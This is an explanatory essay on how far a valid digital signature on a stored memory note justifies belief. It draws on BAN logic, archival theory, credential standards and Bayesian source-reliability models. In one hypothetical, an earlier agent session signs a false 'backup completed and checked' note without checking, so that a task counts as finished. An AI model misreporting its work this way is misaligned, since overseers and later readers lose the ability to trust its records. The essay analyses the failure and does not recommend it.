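# What a valid signature on a memory entitles an agent to believe

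## What does a valid signature on a memory show?

A digital signature is a short piece of data that someone computes from a message with a private key and that anyone can check with the matching public key. Banks, email systems and software publishers use signatures so that recipients can tell which key was used to sign a message and whether anybody altered it on the way. A program that keeps notes can also sign each note when it saves it and check the signature when it reads the note back. A signed record is a stored statement that carries a signature, and the signer is the party whose private key produced that signature. The signer may not be the party who first made the statement, as when a clerk certifies a copy of another person's letter.

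Signed records matter most to an agent (a program or person that acts on its beliefs) with no memory of the events they describe, because it has to take somebody's word for what happened. Philosophers call a statement testimony when one party puts it forward as true and another, who did not observe the facts, uses it as a reason for belief. An agent's credence in a claim is how strongly it believes the claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. An agent with a credence of 0.9 considers the claim nine times as likely to be true as false. In *Authenticity and Integrity in the Digital Environment*, a paper on digital archives, Lynch describes trust in similar terms, as "often a subjective probability that we assign case by case".

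An agent might begin a session with no recall of any earlier one and find a note in its files that reads "The backup was completed and checked," signed with a key it takes to be its own. Storage is running out, and the agent could make room by deleting the original data, but the data would be lost for good unless a good backup exists. The agent can check the signature in a fraction of a second, and it has to decide how much weight to give that check.

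### Keys, hashes and the security property

Signing starts with a pair of keys, which are large numbers that the signer generates together. The signer keeps the private key secret and lets anyone have the public key. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology issues for federal agencies, lays out the steps that follow. The signer runs the message through a hash function, which turns data of any length into a string of fixed length, the digest. A suitable hash function has two properties: nobody can feasibly find an input that yields a digest chosen in advance, and nobody can feasibly find two different inputs that yield the same digest. The digest can therefore stand in for the whole message. The signer combines it with the private key to compute the signature, and stores the signature with the message. (One of the three families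 of algorithm that NIST approves, EdDSA, takes in the message itself without this preliminary hashing.)

To verify the backup note, the agent hashes its current text and gives the digest, the signature and the public key to a verification algorithm, which returns "valid" or "invalid". If somebody has changed "completed" to "attempted" since the signing, the digest will differ and the check will fail. The check detects changes but cannot prevent them. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) notes this limit for integrity services in general.

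All of this requires that nobody without the private key can feasibly produce a valid signature on a message the key holder never signed. Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest (1988), in *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks*, gave this property the exact definition that cryptographers still use. In their definition, the attacker knows the public key and may ask the real signer for signatures on any messages, choosing each one after studying the earlier answers. A scheme is secure if the attacker still cannot feasibly sign any other message, even a nonsensical one.

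"Feasibly" has a technical meaning here. The attacker's computing time may grow only as a polynomial in the security parameter (a number that governs the length of the keys), and his chance of success must fall below one over any such polynomial as the parameter grows. The guarantee also depends on unproved mathematical assumptions. Goldwasser and colleagues proved it for their own scheme by assuming that nobody can factor certain large numbers efficiently. NIST does not expect the algorithms in its 2023 standard to withstand a large quantum computer. For a note a few days old, these are minor concerns compared with the possibility that the signer was wrong.

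Goldwasser and colleagues define forgery as producing a new signature, so someone who gets the real signer to sign a text has not forged anything, whatever the text says. Their example is a notary public, who must sign more or less arbitrary documents on demand and wants to do so without endangering the key. The security property protects even a signer who pays no attention to what he signs, so a reader cannot infer from this property that the signer paid attention.

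A signature covers a single record, and a reader who holds ten validly signed notes cannot tell from the signatures whether there were once eleven. Shirey therefore distinguishes protecting single messages from protecting a whole stream, which must also reveal deleted, inserted or reordered messages. A hash chain supplies part of that protection. The writer puts into each record the digest of the record before it, so removing a record from the middle leaves the next one with a digest that matches nothing. But a reader who doesn't know the latest digest from elsewhere cannot detect that records have been cut off the end, and the key holder can rewrite the chain from any point onwards and sign the new version. An append-only log, to which its operator adds entries but from which nobody may remove any, makes such rewriting much harder to hide. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent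 Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) is a proposed internet standard for such logs. The operator registers each signed statement and returns a receipt, a signed proof that the statement is in the log. Anyone with access can check that the log is consistent and read everything a given signer has registered. So a chain adds some evidence about order and gaps to a single signature, and a log also prevents the signer from quietly withdrawing or replacing a registered statement. Neither makes a false statement true, and Birkholz and colleagues write that transparency "does not prevent dishonest or compromised Issuers, but it holds them accountable".

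### Five questions about a record

A reader who wants to know what to make of a record can ask five things about it:

- Who signed it?
- Has it changed since the signing? (A record is authentic if it comes from the signer it names and has not changed since it was signed.)
- Did the signer believe it at the time of signing? (This is honesty.)
- Is it true? (This is accuracy.)
- Is anything missing? (A set of records is complete if it contains every event of the kind it claims to cover.)

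Security engineers have long distinguished between some of these. Shirey uses "data integrity" only for the constancy of data values, "correctness integrity" for confidence in the information the values represent, and "source integrity" for the trustworthiness of whoever supplied the values.

A valid signature shows, as firmly as the mathematics allows, that the record has not changed since it was signed. It also shows that the signer held this key, but not who the signer was. NIST gives the example of someone who generates a sound key pair, signs a message with it and claims to be the President of the United States. The signature verifies despite the false claim. The agent needs separate grounds for connecting the key to a particular party, and in the backup case those grounds must also support the belief that nobody else has been able to use the key.

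A valid signature does not show whether the signer believed the record. On paper, a signature may mean that the signer wrote the document, witnessed it, received it, approves of what it proposes or thinks it correct. Lynch lists these meanings and points out that a digital signature by itself cannot distinguish among them. It shows that somebody with the key was willing to run a computation on the data. Software that signs every note automatically on saving leaves the same kind of signature as a writer who checks each sentence first. Lynch would like communities to agree on a vocabulary for what their signatures mean, which would help prevent misunderstandings. A signer could attach "I have checked this and believe it" to the record and sign both, but may not believe the attached statement.

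Lynch writes, "An authentic document may faithfully transmit complete falsehoods." Bodies that write standards for signed data agree. A draft of the World Wide Web Consortium's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024), a format for signed digital credentials such as diplomas and licences, warns near the start that a credential can be verifiable without its claims being true. The model had become a web standard by May 2025, according to the consortium's *Verifiable Credentials Overview* (2025). C2PA, a coalition behind a standard for signed information about the origin and editing of images and video, tells the public that such information cannot by itself establish whether the content is "true, accurate or factual". Birkholz and colleagues add that a signature may still verify after people have found the signed information unreliable.

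These organisations would gain from promising more, which makes their caution credible, but nobody needs to take the point on their authority. It follows from the form of the check. Goldwasser and colleagues define verification as a function of three inputs:

V(signature, message, public key) = valid or invalid

The result of verifying a signature depends only on the signature, the message and the public key. The state of the backup disk and the signer's state of mind don't affect it. A better algorithm with the same inputs could make forgery even harder, but it couldn't test whether the message is true, because it would have nothing to check the message against.

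The same reasoning applies to missing records, which are not inputs either. C2PA acknowledges that a picture's attached history may be incomplete. If someone crops a photograph with a program that does not support the standard, the crop may go unrecorded. If someone later signs the picture again with a program that does support it, C2PA treats the new signer as implicitly vouching for the crop. That may be a sensible convention, but a viewer who accepts it relies on the signer's care where the record has a gap.

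### The backup note

Suppose the agent checks the signature and finds it valid. It can now almost rule out that somebody without the key wrote the note or tampered with it. To use illustrative figures, it might reasonably hold a credence of 0.999 that the key holder signed these six words but only 0.7 that a good copy of the data exists. These credences are consistent because they are about different claims. Inferring "it is so" from "the key holder stated it" requires assumptions about the signer that the signature does not supply. Three stories show how this inference can fail even when the signature is valid.

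A note with a valid signature can be false because the signer made a mistake. Suppose an earlier session ran a backup program that lacked permission to read one folder, skipped it and reported success. The session then checked the backup by comparing the files on the backup disk with the program's list of what it had copied. The two matched because the skipped folder was missing from both. The session therefore signed a false note that it believed was true.

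In another story, the earlier session never ran the check. Its operator counted finished tasks, and a signed note was enough to mark this one as finished, so the session wrote the note without believing it. Nobody stole a key or altered a file, and the agent reads exactly what the signer meant it to read. The signature would be just as valid on an honest report, so the agent can't use it to detect the lie.

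The note can also be true and still mislead. An earlier session completed the backup on Monday and checked it properly. On Tuesday the backup disk began to fail, and the session wrote and signed a second note: "Backup disk unreadable. Keep the originals." Somebody later deleted that note, or a storage fault lost it. Monday's note is still accurate about Monday, but it misleads the agent, which wants to know whether a good copy exists today. A hash chain would have exposed the loss if the session had written a third note, because the third would have contained the digest of the second. But Tuesday's note was the last in the chain, so the agent finds a shorter chain in which every signature and digest is valid.

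## What else must be assumed before the agent may believe the record?

The agent needs further premises to get from a valid signature to a belief about the backup. Computer scientists worked out a precise list of such premises while studying authentication protocols, the short exchanges of messages by which two computers confirm each other's identity. Designers of these protocols used to reason informally about what each party could conclude from each message, and they often got it wrong. In 1990 Burrows, Abadi and Needham, in *A Logic of Authentication*, offered a small set of rules for deriving what a party is entitled to believe, now called BAN logic after their initials. They meant the rules for network messages, but a stored note is also a message, from whoever wrote it to whoever reads it later.

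### The three rules

In the logic, P and Q stand for parties, K for a key and X for a statement. "P believes X" means that P may act as though X were true. Belief is all or nothing, so the logic cannot express a credence of 0.7.

The message-meaning rule takes P from a signature to a speaker:

P believes K is Q's public key, and P sees X signed with the matching private key ⟹ P believes Q said X

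"Q said X" means that Q sent a message containing X at some time, possibly long ago. Burrows and colleagues also take it to mean that Q believed X at the time. The premise that the key belongs to Q has to come from outside the logic.

The nonce-verification rule takes P from what Q once said to what Q believes now:

P believes X is fresh, and P believes Q said X ⟹ P believes Q believes X

A statement is fresh if nobody sent it in a message before the current run of the protocol began. Senders usually make a message fresh by including a nonce, an expression invented for the purpose, such as a timestamp or a number used only once. The logic divides time into the past and the present, which begins with the current run. Beliefs from the past do not automatically carry over into the present, but the logic assumes that beliefs held in the present last for the whole run. So if X is fresh, Q can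 only have said it in the present and must still believe it.

The jurisdiction rule takes P from Q's belief to the fact itself:

P believes Q controls X, and P believes Q believes X ⟹ P believes X

"Q controls X" means that Q has jurisdiction over X, that is, Q is an authority on X and others should trust Q about it. Jurisdiction covers particular statements, so P may treat Q as an authority on encryption keys and nothing else.

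Kerberos, a login system that MIT developed, shows the rules working as intended. Two parties, A and B, want a secret key to talk to each other, and both trust a server. The server sends A a new key and a timestamp, encrypted with another key that only A and the server share. By a version of the message-meaning rule for shared keys, A concludes that the server said the new key was good. Because the timestamp is recent, A concludes that the server still believes this. A assumed from the start that the server has jurisdiction over such keys, so it believes the new key is good. Burrows and colleagues single out one major assumption in this proof, that A's clock agrees with the server's. Otherwise, A can't tell from the timestamp whether the message is recent.

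### Where a memory gets stuck

Let P be the agent, Q the earlier session that signed the note, and X the statement "The backup was completed and checked". The signature is valid, and the agent accepts that K is the earlier session's key. The message-meaning rule therefore applies, and the agent may believe that the earlier session said X.

The nonce-verification rule then requires X to be fresh. The derivation stops here, because the note comes from an earlier session and the agent's present begins, at the earliest, with its current one. The jurisdiction rule doesn't apply either, because it requires "Q believes X" as a premise and the agent has only "Q said X". Even if the earlier session was a perfect authority on backups, the agent can derive only that the session once said the backup was done and, under the 1990 definition, believed it at the time.

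Burrows and colleagues found the same shortfall in a draft of X.509, an international standard for signed communication, and treated it as a serious fault. The draft suggested that in one version of the protocol the recipient need not check the timestamp on the opening message. Without that check, the recipient can derive only that the sender said X, not that the sender believes it. An intruder could therefore replay one of the sender's old messages and then impersonate the sender. Similarly, someone who can write to the agent's files but doesn't have the key could replace a recent warning with an older, reassuring note, and the old signature would still verify.

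In a network protocol the remedy is to accept only recent messages. An agent can't require its memories to be recent, because it keeps them to read later. The logic doesn't fix the length of an epoch, so the agent could move the start of the present back to Monday, when the earlier session wrote the note. But the logic also assumes that beliefs stay stable throughout the present. That is reasonable for an exchange that takes a few seconds. Over a week, it means assuming that the session's beliefs would not have changed, even after an event like Tuesday's disk failure, which is the kind that would have changed them.

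Another workaround is to sign the note again. The logic counts a whole message as fresh if any part of it is fresh, so a program that holds the key could add today's random number to Monday's note and sign the two together. The nonce-verification rule would then let the agent conclude that the signer believes the note today. Bleeker and Meertens, in *A semantics for BAN logic*, a later attempt to give the logic a precise meaning, point out that a message can contain "old news" next to new data, so the whole is fresh although some parts are not. The inference is safe if signers sign only what they still believe. But a program that re-signs files on a schedule does not recheck their contents, and the session that did the work may have ended days ago.

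A better repair is to put dates into the derivation and state the missing premise openly:

- The earlier session said on Monday that there was a good backup.
- If it said so on Monday, there was a good backup on Monday. (This is jurisdiction, with a date.)
- If there was a good backup on Monday, there is a good backup today. (This is persistence.)

The persistence premise is about backup disks, and neither the signature nor the signer's authority bears on it. How safe it is depends on the claim. If somebody completed and checked the backup on Monday, that will always be true, but the claim that a good copy exists now could become false at any time. The result of a calculation stays correct indefinitely, the condition of a disk usually lasts for months, and a colleague's travel plans may not last the day. So the agent can learn little from a note's age unless it also knows how quickly things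 of that kind change.

A signer can help by saying how long a statement is good for. A credential in the W3C format may include start and end dates for its validity, and a pointer for checking whether the issuer has suspended or revoked it. A credential with neither date counts as valid indefinitely, which is sensible for a university degree but not for a note about a disk. If its note has no expiry date, the agent has to estimate how long the note stays reliable or check the disk. Reading a few files back from the backup would take minutes and would let the agent observe most of what it would otherwise assume under the persistence premise.

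### What happened to honesty

The 1990 logic of Burrows and colleagues can't detect a lying signer, because it doesn't model lying. It allows for hostile intruders who interfere with messages, but it follows the beliefs of trustworthy parties and sets aside the problem of authenticating an untrustworthy one. When Burrows and colleagues translate a real protocol into the logic, they require every party to believe the statements it sends, since the rules would otherwise lead to false conclusions. Suppose the earlier session didn't believe the note and signed it only because its operator was counting finished tasks. Even if the agent applied the message-meaning rule correctly, it would falsely conclude that the session had believed the note, because the logic assumes that parties believe what they send.

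In *A Semantics for a Logic of Authentication*, Abadi and Tuttle (1991) argued against building in the assumption that parties are honest, meaning that they send only what they believe. Some reasonable protocols require a party to pass on a message it doesn't necessarily believe. Abadi and Tuttle also thought honesty had no clear general definition. Whether a program sends only what it believes depends on its surroundings as well as its instructions, so the same program may be honest in one system but not in another. The best definition they knew of was circular in a way that sometimes left it with no solution, or with several.

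They noticed that the old logic used honesty only to get from "Q said X" to "Q believes X", and used that belief only to apply the jurisdiction rule. But Q can't convince anybody of X by silently believing it. Q has to send a message, so jurisdiction might as well attach to the sending. They gave "Q says X" the meaning that Q has sent X in the present epoch, removed belief from the meaning of "said", and rewrote the two rules:

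X is fresh, and Q said X ⟹ Q says X

Q controls X, and Q says X ⟹ X

In the revised logic, P can still derive X from the same kinds of premises as before, about the key, the freshness of the message and Q's authority, but can no longer derive that Q believes X. For an old record, the revised logic supports fewer conclusions than the original did. The agent may conclude that the earlier session once said the backup was done, but nothing about what the session believed.

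Abadi and Tuttle's semantics drops the assumption that signers are honest, but an agent still relies on a signer's honesty when it grants jurisdiction. Q has jurisdiction over X if, throughout the present epoch, X is true whenever Q says it. A signer that says X when X is false lacks jurisdiction, whether it lied or made a mistake, so an agent that grants jurisdiction is assuming that the signer is both honest and competent. Combining the two assumptions simplifies the logic but hides a difference between failures that need different remedies. A session that skipped a folder by accident needs a better checking procedure, while one that signed a false record to get credit needs different incentives. The definition also covers only the present epoch, so a signer with jurisdiction today does not have jurisdiction, in this sense, over what it said on Monday. The jurisdiction premise in the repaired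 derivation above therefore needs a date too.

Bleeker and Meertens went back to belief and defined jurisdiction as a plain conditional:

Q controls X = if Q believes X, then X

In their notation, if Q believes X then Q "rightly believes" X, which means that Q believes X and X is true. This definition covers only competence, so a habitual liar can satisfy it if his beliefs are correct. They bring honesty back in two places. They count X as fresh only if anyone who has sent a statement together with X believes that statement. They also restrict their proof of correctness to protocols in which a party sends a statement only when the assumptions imply that the party believes it. They call the resulting restrictions inelegant, but report that for most of them they have a simple protocol that breaks the restriction and leads to a false conclusion. Separating competence from honesty is more useful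 to an agent reading a memory, because the agent can ask whether the earlier session was in a position to know about the backup, and separately whether it wrote down what it knew.

The conditional holds automatically if X is true, and also if Q doesn't believe X. To confirm the earlier session's jurisdiction over this particular statement by examining the statement, the agent would have to find out whether the backup exists, and then it wouldn't need the note. It therefore needs general grounds, such as a record of earlier sessions that believed similar things and turned out to be right. Such grounds can be stronger or weaker, which all-or-nothing jurisdiction can't represent.

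### Copied text

The agent must also decide whether the signer "said" everything above its signature. Suppose the earlier session pasted a line from the backup company's website into its notes, "All customer backups are healthy", and then signed the file. On a plain reading, the signature makes the session the author of that claim. Abadi and Tuttle introduced a mark for forwarded text, so that a party can pass on a message without being held to have said it. If the session had marked the line, the agent would know that the claim came from somewhere else and would have to ask whether the company has jurisdiction over it. But one of their axioms treats a party as having said any text that it marks as forwarded but never received.

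A signer may be unable to read what it signs. In the X.509 protocol the sender signs a message that includes an encrypted section, and Burrows and colleagues observed that nothing in the message shows that the signer knows what the section contains. Somebody could intercept the message and replace the original signature with their own without being able to read the encrypted section. Burrows and colleagues proposed that the sender sign the secret data before encrypting it. An agent does much the same as the interceptor, though perhaps without meaning harm, when it signs a compressed archive or a file that another program produced.

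### What "believes" amounts to at the end

The word "believes" in the last line of a derivation is weaker than it sounds. Abadi and Tuttle define it using runs, which are complete possible histories of the system. A party's good runs are those in which its initial assumptions are true at the start. The party believes X if X is true in every good run that it can't tell apart from the actual one. They could not use knowledge, which is stricter and requires X to be true in every such run, good or not. In some possible run a malicious outsider has guessed the key by luck, so no party could ever know that a key was safe.

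In the simple case, where nobody's assumptions are about anybody else's beliefs, "P believes X" means P knows that either X is true or one of P's assumptions is false. So even if the agent completes the repaired derivation, it has established only that a good backup exists now unless the key was not the earlier session's, the session was wrong or dishonest about backups on Monday, or the disk has changed since. The signature rules out one other possibility, that somebody without the key wrote or altered the note.

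Bleeker and Meertens prove that if a party's initial beliefs are right, the beliefs it derives from them are also right. They add that their standard of correctness for protocols does not cover intruders and impostors.

On this reading, if P knows that one of its assumptions is false, P would count as believing everything, because "either X is true or an assumption is false" then holds for every X. Abadi and Tuttle describe a modified definition, due to Shoham and Moses, under which such a party believes only what it knows without the assumptions. An agent that learns its key has leaked should likewise give up what it derived from notes signed with that key, unless it has other support for those beliefs.

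### Recognising one's own messages

BAN logic also assumes that each party can recognise and ignore its own messages. Ordinary computers meet this assumption easily, but an agent without recall may not. Burrows and colleagues call the assumption realistic, and the message-meaning rule for shared keys depends on it. If P and Q share a key and P sees a message encrypted under it, P may attribute the message to Q only if P didn't write it. In Abadi and Tuttle's model, a party can always tell whether it wrote a message, because its state includes a history of every action it has performed.

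An agent that starts each session with a blank memory has no such history except the files whose authorship is in question. If the agent and the earlier session count as one party, the logic requires the agent to ignore the note. This rule suits a party with a complete history, which learns nothing from hearing its own words again, but it would make the agent's memory useless.

If the agent's earlier and current sessions count as two parties, the agent may read a note from the earlier one as testimony. But both sessions sign with the same key, so the agent can't tell from the signature which one wrote a given note. Suppose the agent writes "Backup is probably fine" early in a long session, loses that part of its working memory, and later finds the line in its files with a valid signature. It may mistake its own guess for an independent report from a session that had looked at the disk. If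 it also reads an earlier session's note from Monday, it may think two independent reports agree when it has only one. A session identifier inside each signed record would let the agent detect this, as long as it still knows which session it is in.

### The same line in archives, standards and courts

Professions that handle records drew a similar line without formal logic. Luciana Duranti, an archival theorist, separates a record's reliability from its authenticity. A reliable record can stand for the facts it is about, and its reliability depends on who wrote it, whether it is complete in form, and how closely anyone controlled the procedure for making it. An authentic record is what it appears to be, and nobody has tampered with it. Authenticity depends largely on how people transmit and keep the record afterwards. Good custody can preserve whatever reliability a record had when its author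 finished it, but can't add any. A signature helps with custody, so on this view Monday's note is exactly as reliable now as it was on Monday.

W3C's standard for digital credentials distinguishes verification from validation. Verifying a credential means evaluating whether it is an authentic and current statement of its issuer, which includes checking for revocation if the credential provides for that. Validating a claim means deciding whether, coming from this issuer, it is good enough for a particular use. Verification corresponds roughly to the message-meaning rule and part of the nonce-verification rule, and validation corresponds to the jurisdiction rule. The standard specifies verification in detail but leaves validation to the reader. How a verifier decides which issuers to trust, "and for what data or purposes", is outside its scope.

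To use credentials under the standard, a holder bundles them into a presentation, which should be very short-lived and tied to a challenge from the verifier. The challenge serves as a nonce, showing that somebody assembled the presentation just now, but a degree certificate inside it may be eleven years old. When the holder is also the issuer, W3C classes the claims as self-asserted, even if they carry the same kind of signature as other claims. An agent's notes to itself would fall into this class.

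For images and video, C2PA checks only whether the information about a file's history is well formed, free from tampering and signed by someone on a known list of trusted signers. When an editor combines several pictures into one, the editing program checks each picture's credentials and records the result in the new file. A later viewer usually can't repeat the check, because the new file doesn't contain the original pictures. Like the agent with its backup note, the viewer has a signed statement that someone carried out a check earlier.

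C2PA hopes that its credentials will improve the chances of getting footage of police violence admitted in court. In the United States, how much they would help depends partly on Rule 902 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which lists items that a party can offer without calling a witness to show that they are authentic. Two paragraphs added in 2017 cover electronic material, and both require a certificate from a qualified person. Paragraph (13) covers records generated by an electronic process or system that produces an accurate result, and paragraph (14) covers data copied from a device, storage medium or file. According to the advisory committee's note, copies are usually authenticated by comparing their hash values with those of the originals, and matching values show that they are duplicates.

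According to the committee's note, a certificate establishes only authenticity, although the phrase "accurate result" in paragraph (13) might suggest that it also settles whether the contents are right. The other side may still object on other grounds, for instance that the record is hearsay (a statement made out of court and offered as proof of what it asserts). In the committee's example, the certificate shows that a spreadsheet came from the computer, but the opposing party can still argue that the information in it is unreliable.

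## How should credence depend on the signer's reliability?

In authentication logic, an agent either grants a signer jurisdiction and believes what it signs, or withholds jurisdiction and learns nothing about the world. Most signers deserve partial trust, which an agent can express with probabilities. To separate the signer's reliability from the question of who signed, assume for now that the key belongs to the signer and that nobody else has used it. Let X be the claim that there is a good backup, and assume that nothing has happened to the disk since the signer wrote the note.

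### The likelihood ratio

Two numbers describe how the signer behaves:

- a is the chance that the signer signs "X" if X is true.
- b is the chance that the signer signs "X" if X is false.

Before reading the note, the agent has some credence in X, called its prior. The chance that X is true and the signer signs "X" is the prior times a. The chance that X is false and the signer signs "X" anyway is one minus the prior, times b. Once the agent has found the signed note, only these two possibilities remain. Dividing the first by the second gives:

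posterior odds = prior odds × a/b

The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4. The likelihood ratio, a/b, measures how strongly the note supports X. D'Agostini (2010) writes Bayes's rule in this form in *A defense of Columbo*, an introduction to probabilistic reasoning about evidence in court.

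Suppose that a is 0.95 and b is 0.05, so a/b is 19. An agent with a prior credence of 0.5 has odds of 1, which the signature raises to 19, a credence of 0.95. Now suppose the note claims that a full backup finished in two minutes, when such backups normally take hours, and the agent's prior is only 0.01. Its odds rise from 1/99 to 19/99, a credence of 0.16. The signer is equally reliable in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the prior. D'Agostini gives a medical example with invented figures. A positive HIV test is about 500 times as likely in an infected person as in a healthy one, but if only one person in 400 has the virus, a randomly chosen person who tests positive has a probability of about 0.56 of being infected.

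An agent can estimate a and b from earlier notes whose truth it later learned, but the share of those notes that were true is not enough. If 95% of backups succeed and a session signs "X" after every one without looking, 95% of its notes are true. Yet a and b are both 1, so the ratio is 1 and a note gives no evidence about whether the backup succeeded. To estimate b, the agent has to collect the cases in which the backup was bad and count how often the signer signed "X" anyway. There may be few such cases. If 20 backups out of 400 were bad and the signer signed "X" after one of them, the estimate of b is 0.05, but one more false note would have doubled it and halved the ratio.

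### What the signature adds

The signature's contribution shows up when the agent compares a signed note with an unsigned one. Suppose that somebody who wants the agent to believe X has planted a fifth of the unsigned notes, and that this person writes "X" whether or not it is true. The other four fifths come from the signer. The ratio for an unsigned note is then:

(0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2) = 0.96 / 0.24 = 4

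From a prior of 0.5, the agent's credence rises to 0.80 for the unsigned note and to 0.95 for the signed one. The signature removes the 0.2 from the numerator and denominator, which restores the ratio to a/b. It cannot raise the ratio further, because a and b describe the signer's behavior, which is the same with or without a key.

How much a valid signature should change an agent's credence in a note depends on the signer's reliability. The table holds the share of planted notes fixed at a fifth and the prior at 0.5.

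| Signer | a | b | Ratio if unsigned | Ratio if signed | Credence if unsigned | Credence if signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very careful | 0.95 | 0.001 | 4.8 | 950 | 0.83 | 0.999 |
| As above | 0.95 | 0.05 | 4 | 19 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Careless | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

When a fifth of notes are planted, the likelihood ratio for an unsigned note cannot exceed 5, however careful the signer is. A very careful signer therefore gains a great deal from signing, while a careless one gains almost nothing because its own false notes already outnumber the planted ones.

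The ratio a/b also limits what the agent may infer from evidence it knows only through the note. Suppose the note reads "I restored every file and compared it with the original." If the agent had watched that test, it could be practically certain of the backup. D'Agostini analyzes secondhand reports of such evidence. He divides the chance of a false report by the chance of a correct one and calls the result the "lie factor", which here is b/a. He shows that the ratio for the report cannot exceed a/b, however strong the evidence would be at first hand. If the lie factor is 1/100, evidence with a ratio of a million when seen directly has a ratio of at most 100 when reported. He thinks even factors of 1/100 or 1/1,000 can be generous in practice. So a signer can't make a note more convincing by describing a more impressive test, unless signers who describe such tests are less often wrong.

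### When the agent does not know how reliable the signer is

So far we have assumed that the agent knows a and b, but it may have no idea how reliable the signer is, or it may suspect that something has broken. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, by Bovens and Hartmann, uses two extreme kinds of source as reference points: a truth-teller, which always reports correctly, and a randomizer, which flips a coin to decide whether to affirm or deny a claim. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, by Collins and colleagues (2018), describes a related model by Bovens and Hartmann in which the source's reliability is also unknown, and the agent revises its opinions of the source and the claim together.

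Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.9 that the signer is a truth-teller and 0.1 that it is a randomizer. If X is true, the chance of a signed "X" is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.95. If X is false, only a randomizer can sign "X", so the chance is 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05. These are the values of a and b from before, so a single note changes the agent's credence in X by as much as it did when the agent knew those values.

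The note is also evidence about the signer. If X has a prior of 0.01, a truth-teller would sign "X" only one time in a hundred, and a randomizer would do so half the time. The two possibilities have weights of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so the agent's credence that the signer is a truth-teller falls from 0.9 to 0.009/0.059, or about 0.15. If anything, the signature ensures this loss of trust, because the agent can't blame the surprising note on a forger.

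The surprising note also lowers the agent's trust in everything else with the same signature. Suppose the agent next reads a note from this signer asserting Y, a claim about a different matter, on which its prior is 0.5. Before the surprising note, reading this one would have raised its credence in Y to 0.95, but now it raises it only to 0.58. *Modelling Competing Legal Arguments using Bayesian Model Comparison and Averaging* (Neil, Fenton and colleagues, 2019) includes the same effect in its account of trials. It gives each source's credibility its own variable, so that when new facts discredit a source, every part of the argument that relies on that source loses support.

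An unsurprising note has no such effect. At a prior of 0.5 the agent's trust in the signer stays at 0.9, and at a prior of 0.9 it rises to 0.94. People seem to reason in roughly this way. *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model*, a study of how people judge political sources, reports that Collins and colleagues found participants judged sources less reliable when those sources made claims the participants thought implausible.

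An honest signer can lose the agent's trust by reporting something true but surprising, such as "Backup disk unreadable. Keep the originals" when disks rarely fail. The agent can correct this by looking at the disk. If the disk is unreadable, the agent's credence that the signer is a truth-teller rises to 0.95, above its starting value. If the disk is fine, the credence falls to zero, since a truth-teller is never wrong. The agent should judge a signer by how plausible its claims sound only until it can check them.

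For an agent that knows only that the signer does better than chance, Bovens and Hartmann suggest treating every pair of values with a greater than b as equally likely and averaging the resulting credences. One note then raises a credence of 0.5 to 0.69, and a credence of 0.01 to about 0.05. This method ignores the fact that the note itself makes some values of a and b more probable than others. An agent that applies Bayes's rule throughout has to average a and b instead, which gives 2/3 and 1/3, a ratio of 2, and credences of 0.67 and 0.02. The two methods nearly agree about ordinary claims but differ by more than a factor of two about surprising ones. *Knowledge through social networks* assumes a similar figure, that a source people have never met is right with a probability of about 0.66. A valid signature from an unknown party therefore roughly doubles the odds that the claim is true.

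### Olsson's rule for updating trust

Erik Olsson, a philosopher, proposed another way to revise belief and trust together. Where Bovens and Hartmann allow two kinds of source, Olsson allows any reliability x between 0 and 1, where x is the chance that the source is right. A source with x below one half is anti-reliable, that is, wrong more often than right. Von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, set out the two equations at the centre of his model. Write P for the agent's present credence in X, and t for the average of x over everything the agent considers possible. When the source asserts X:

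new credence in X = tP / [tP + (1 − t)(1 − P)]

new weight on x = old weight × [xP + (1 − x)(1 − P)] / [tP + (1 − t)(1 − P)]

The first equation is the a/b rule with a = t and b = 1 − t. The second equation shifts weight towards high reliability if the agent already thought X probable, and towards low reliability if it thought X improbable.

How far a surprising note lowers the agent's trust depends on its prior distribution over the signer's reliability, x. If the agent puts 0.9 of the weight on x = 1 and 0.1 on x = 0.5, the results are the same as in the model of truth-tellers and randomizers, and the next note about an even matter raises its credence only to 0.58. Suppose instead that it starts with a smooth distribution that has the same average of 0.95 and most of its weight near 1 (a beta distribution with parameters 19 and 1). The surprising note again raises its credence in X to 0.16,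 but its average trust falls only to 0.91, so the next note about an even matter raises its credence to 0.91. The first prior suits a program that either works or is broken, while the second suits a human expert, who is unlikely to be answering at random.

In Olsson's model, the agent's estimate of the source's reliability can also fall below one half. Von Sydow and colleagues start their simulated agents with a wide distribution over reliability that averages 0.67. Two notes asserting unrelated claims, each with a prior of 0.01, would lower that average to 0.40. After that, a signed "Y" would make the agent less confident of Y. That is correct if the signer knows the truth and regularly states the opposite, but few broken programs do that. For a malfunctioning signer, Bovens and Hartmann's assumption seems safer, since at worst the agent ignores the note.

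The rule has shown little advantage in simulations. Von Sydow and colleagues review their earlier experiments in which isolated agents each received ten pieces of evidence. Agents that revised their trust did about as well as agents that kept it fixed at 0.66, and slightly worse when the true reliability was well above one half. Revising trust helped somewhat when the agents' priors matched the real base rates. It also makes the order of the evidence matter. One report for X and one against may not cancel out, as they always do when trust is fixed, because the first report changes how much weight the agent gives the second.

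Part of the problem is that the two equations update belief and trust separately. After a surprising note, the agent should think that X is probably true if the signer is a truth-teller and probably false if it isn't. Olsson's rule stores one number for X and one distribution for the signer, so it loses this connection. If the signer in the truth-teller or randomizer example signs "X" a second time, with a prior of 0.01 for X and the randomizer tossing its coin afresh, tracking all the combinations gives a credence of 0.27, while applying Olsson's equations twice gives 0.21. Von Sydow and colleagues accept that Olsson's agents may be called "naive" Bayesians for reasons of this sort, and they treat the model as a rule of thumb whose value has to be shown in tests.

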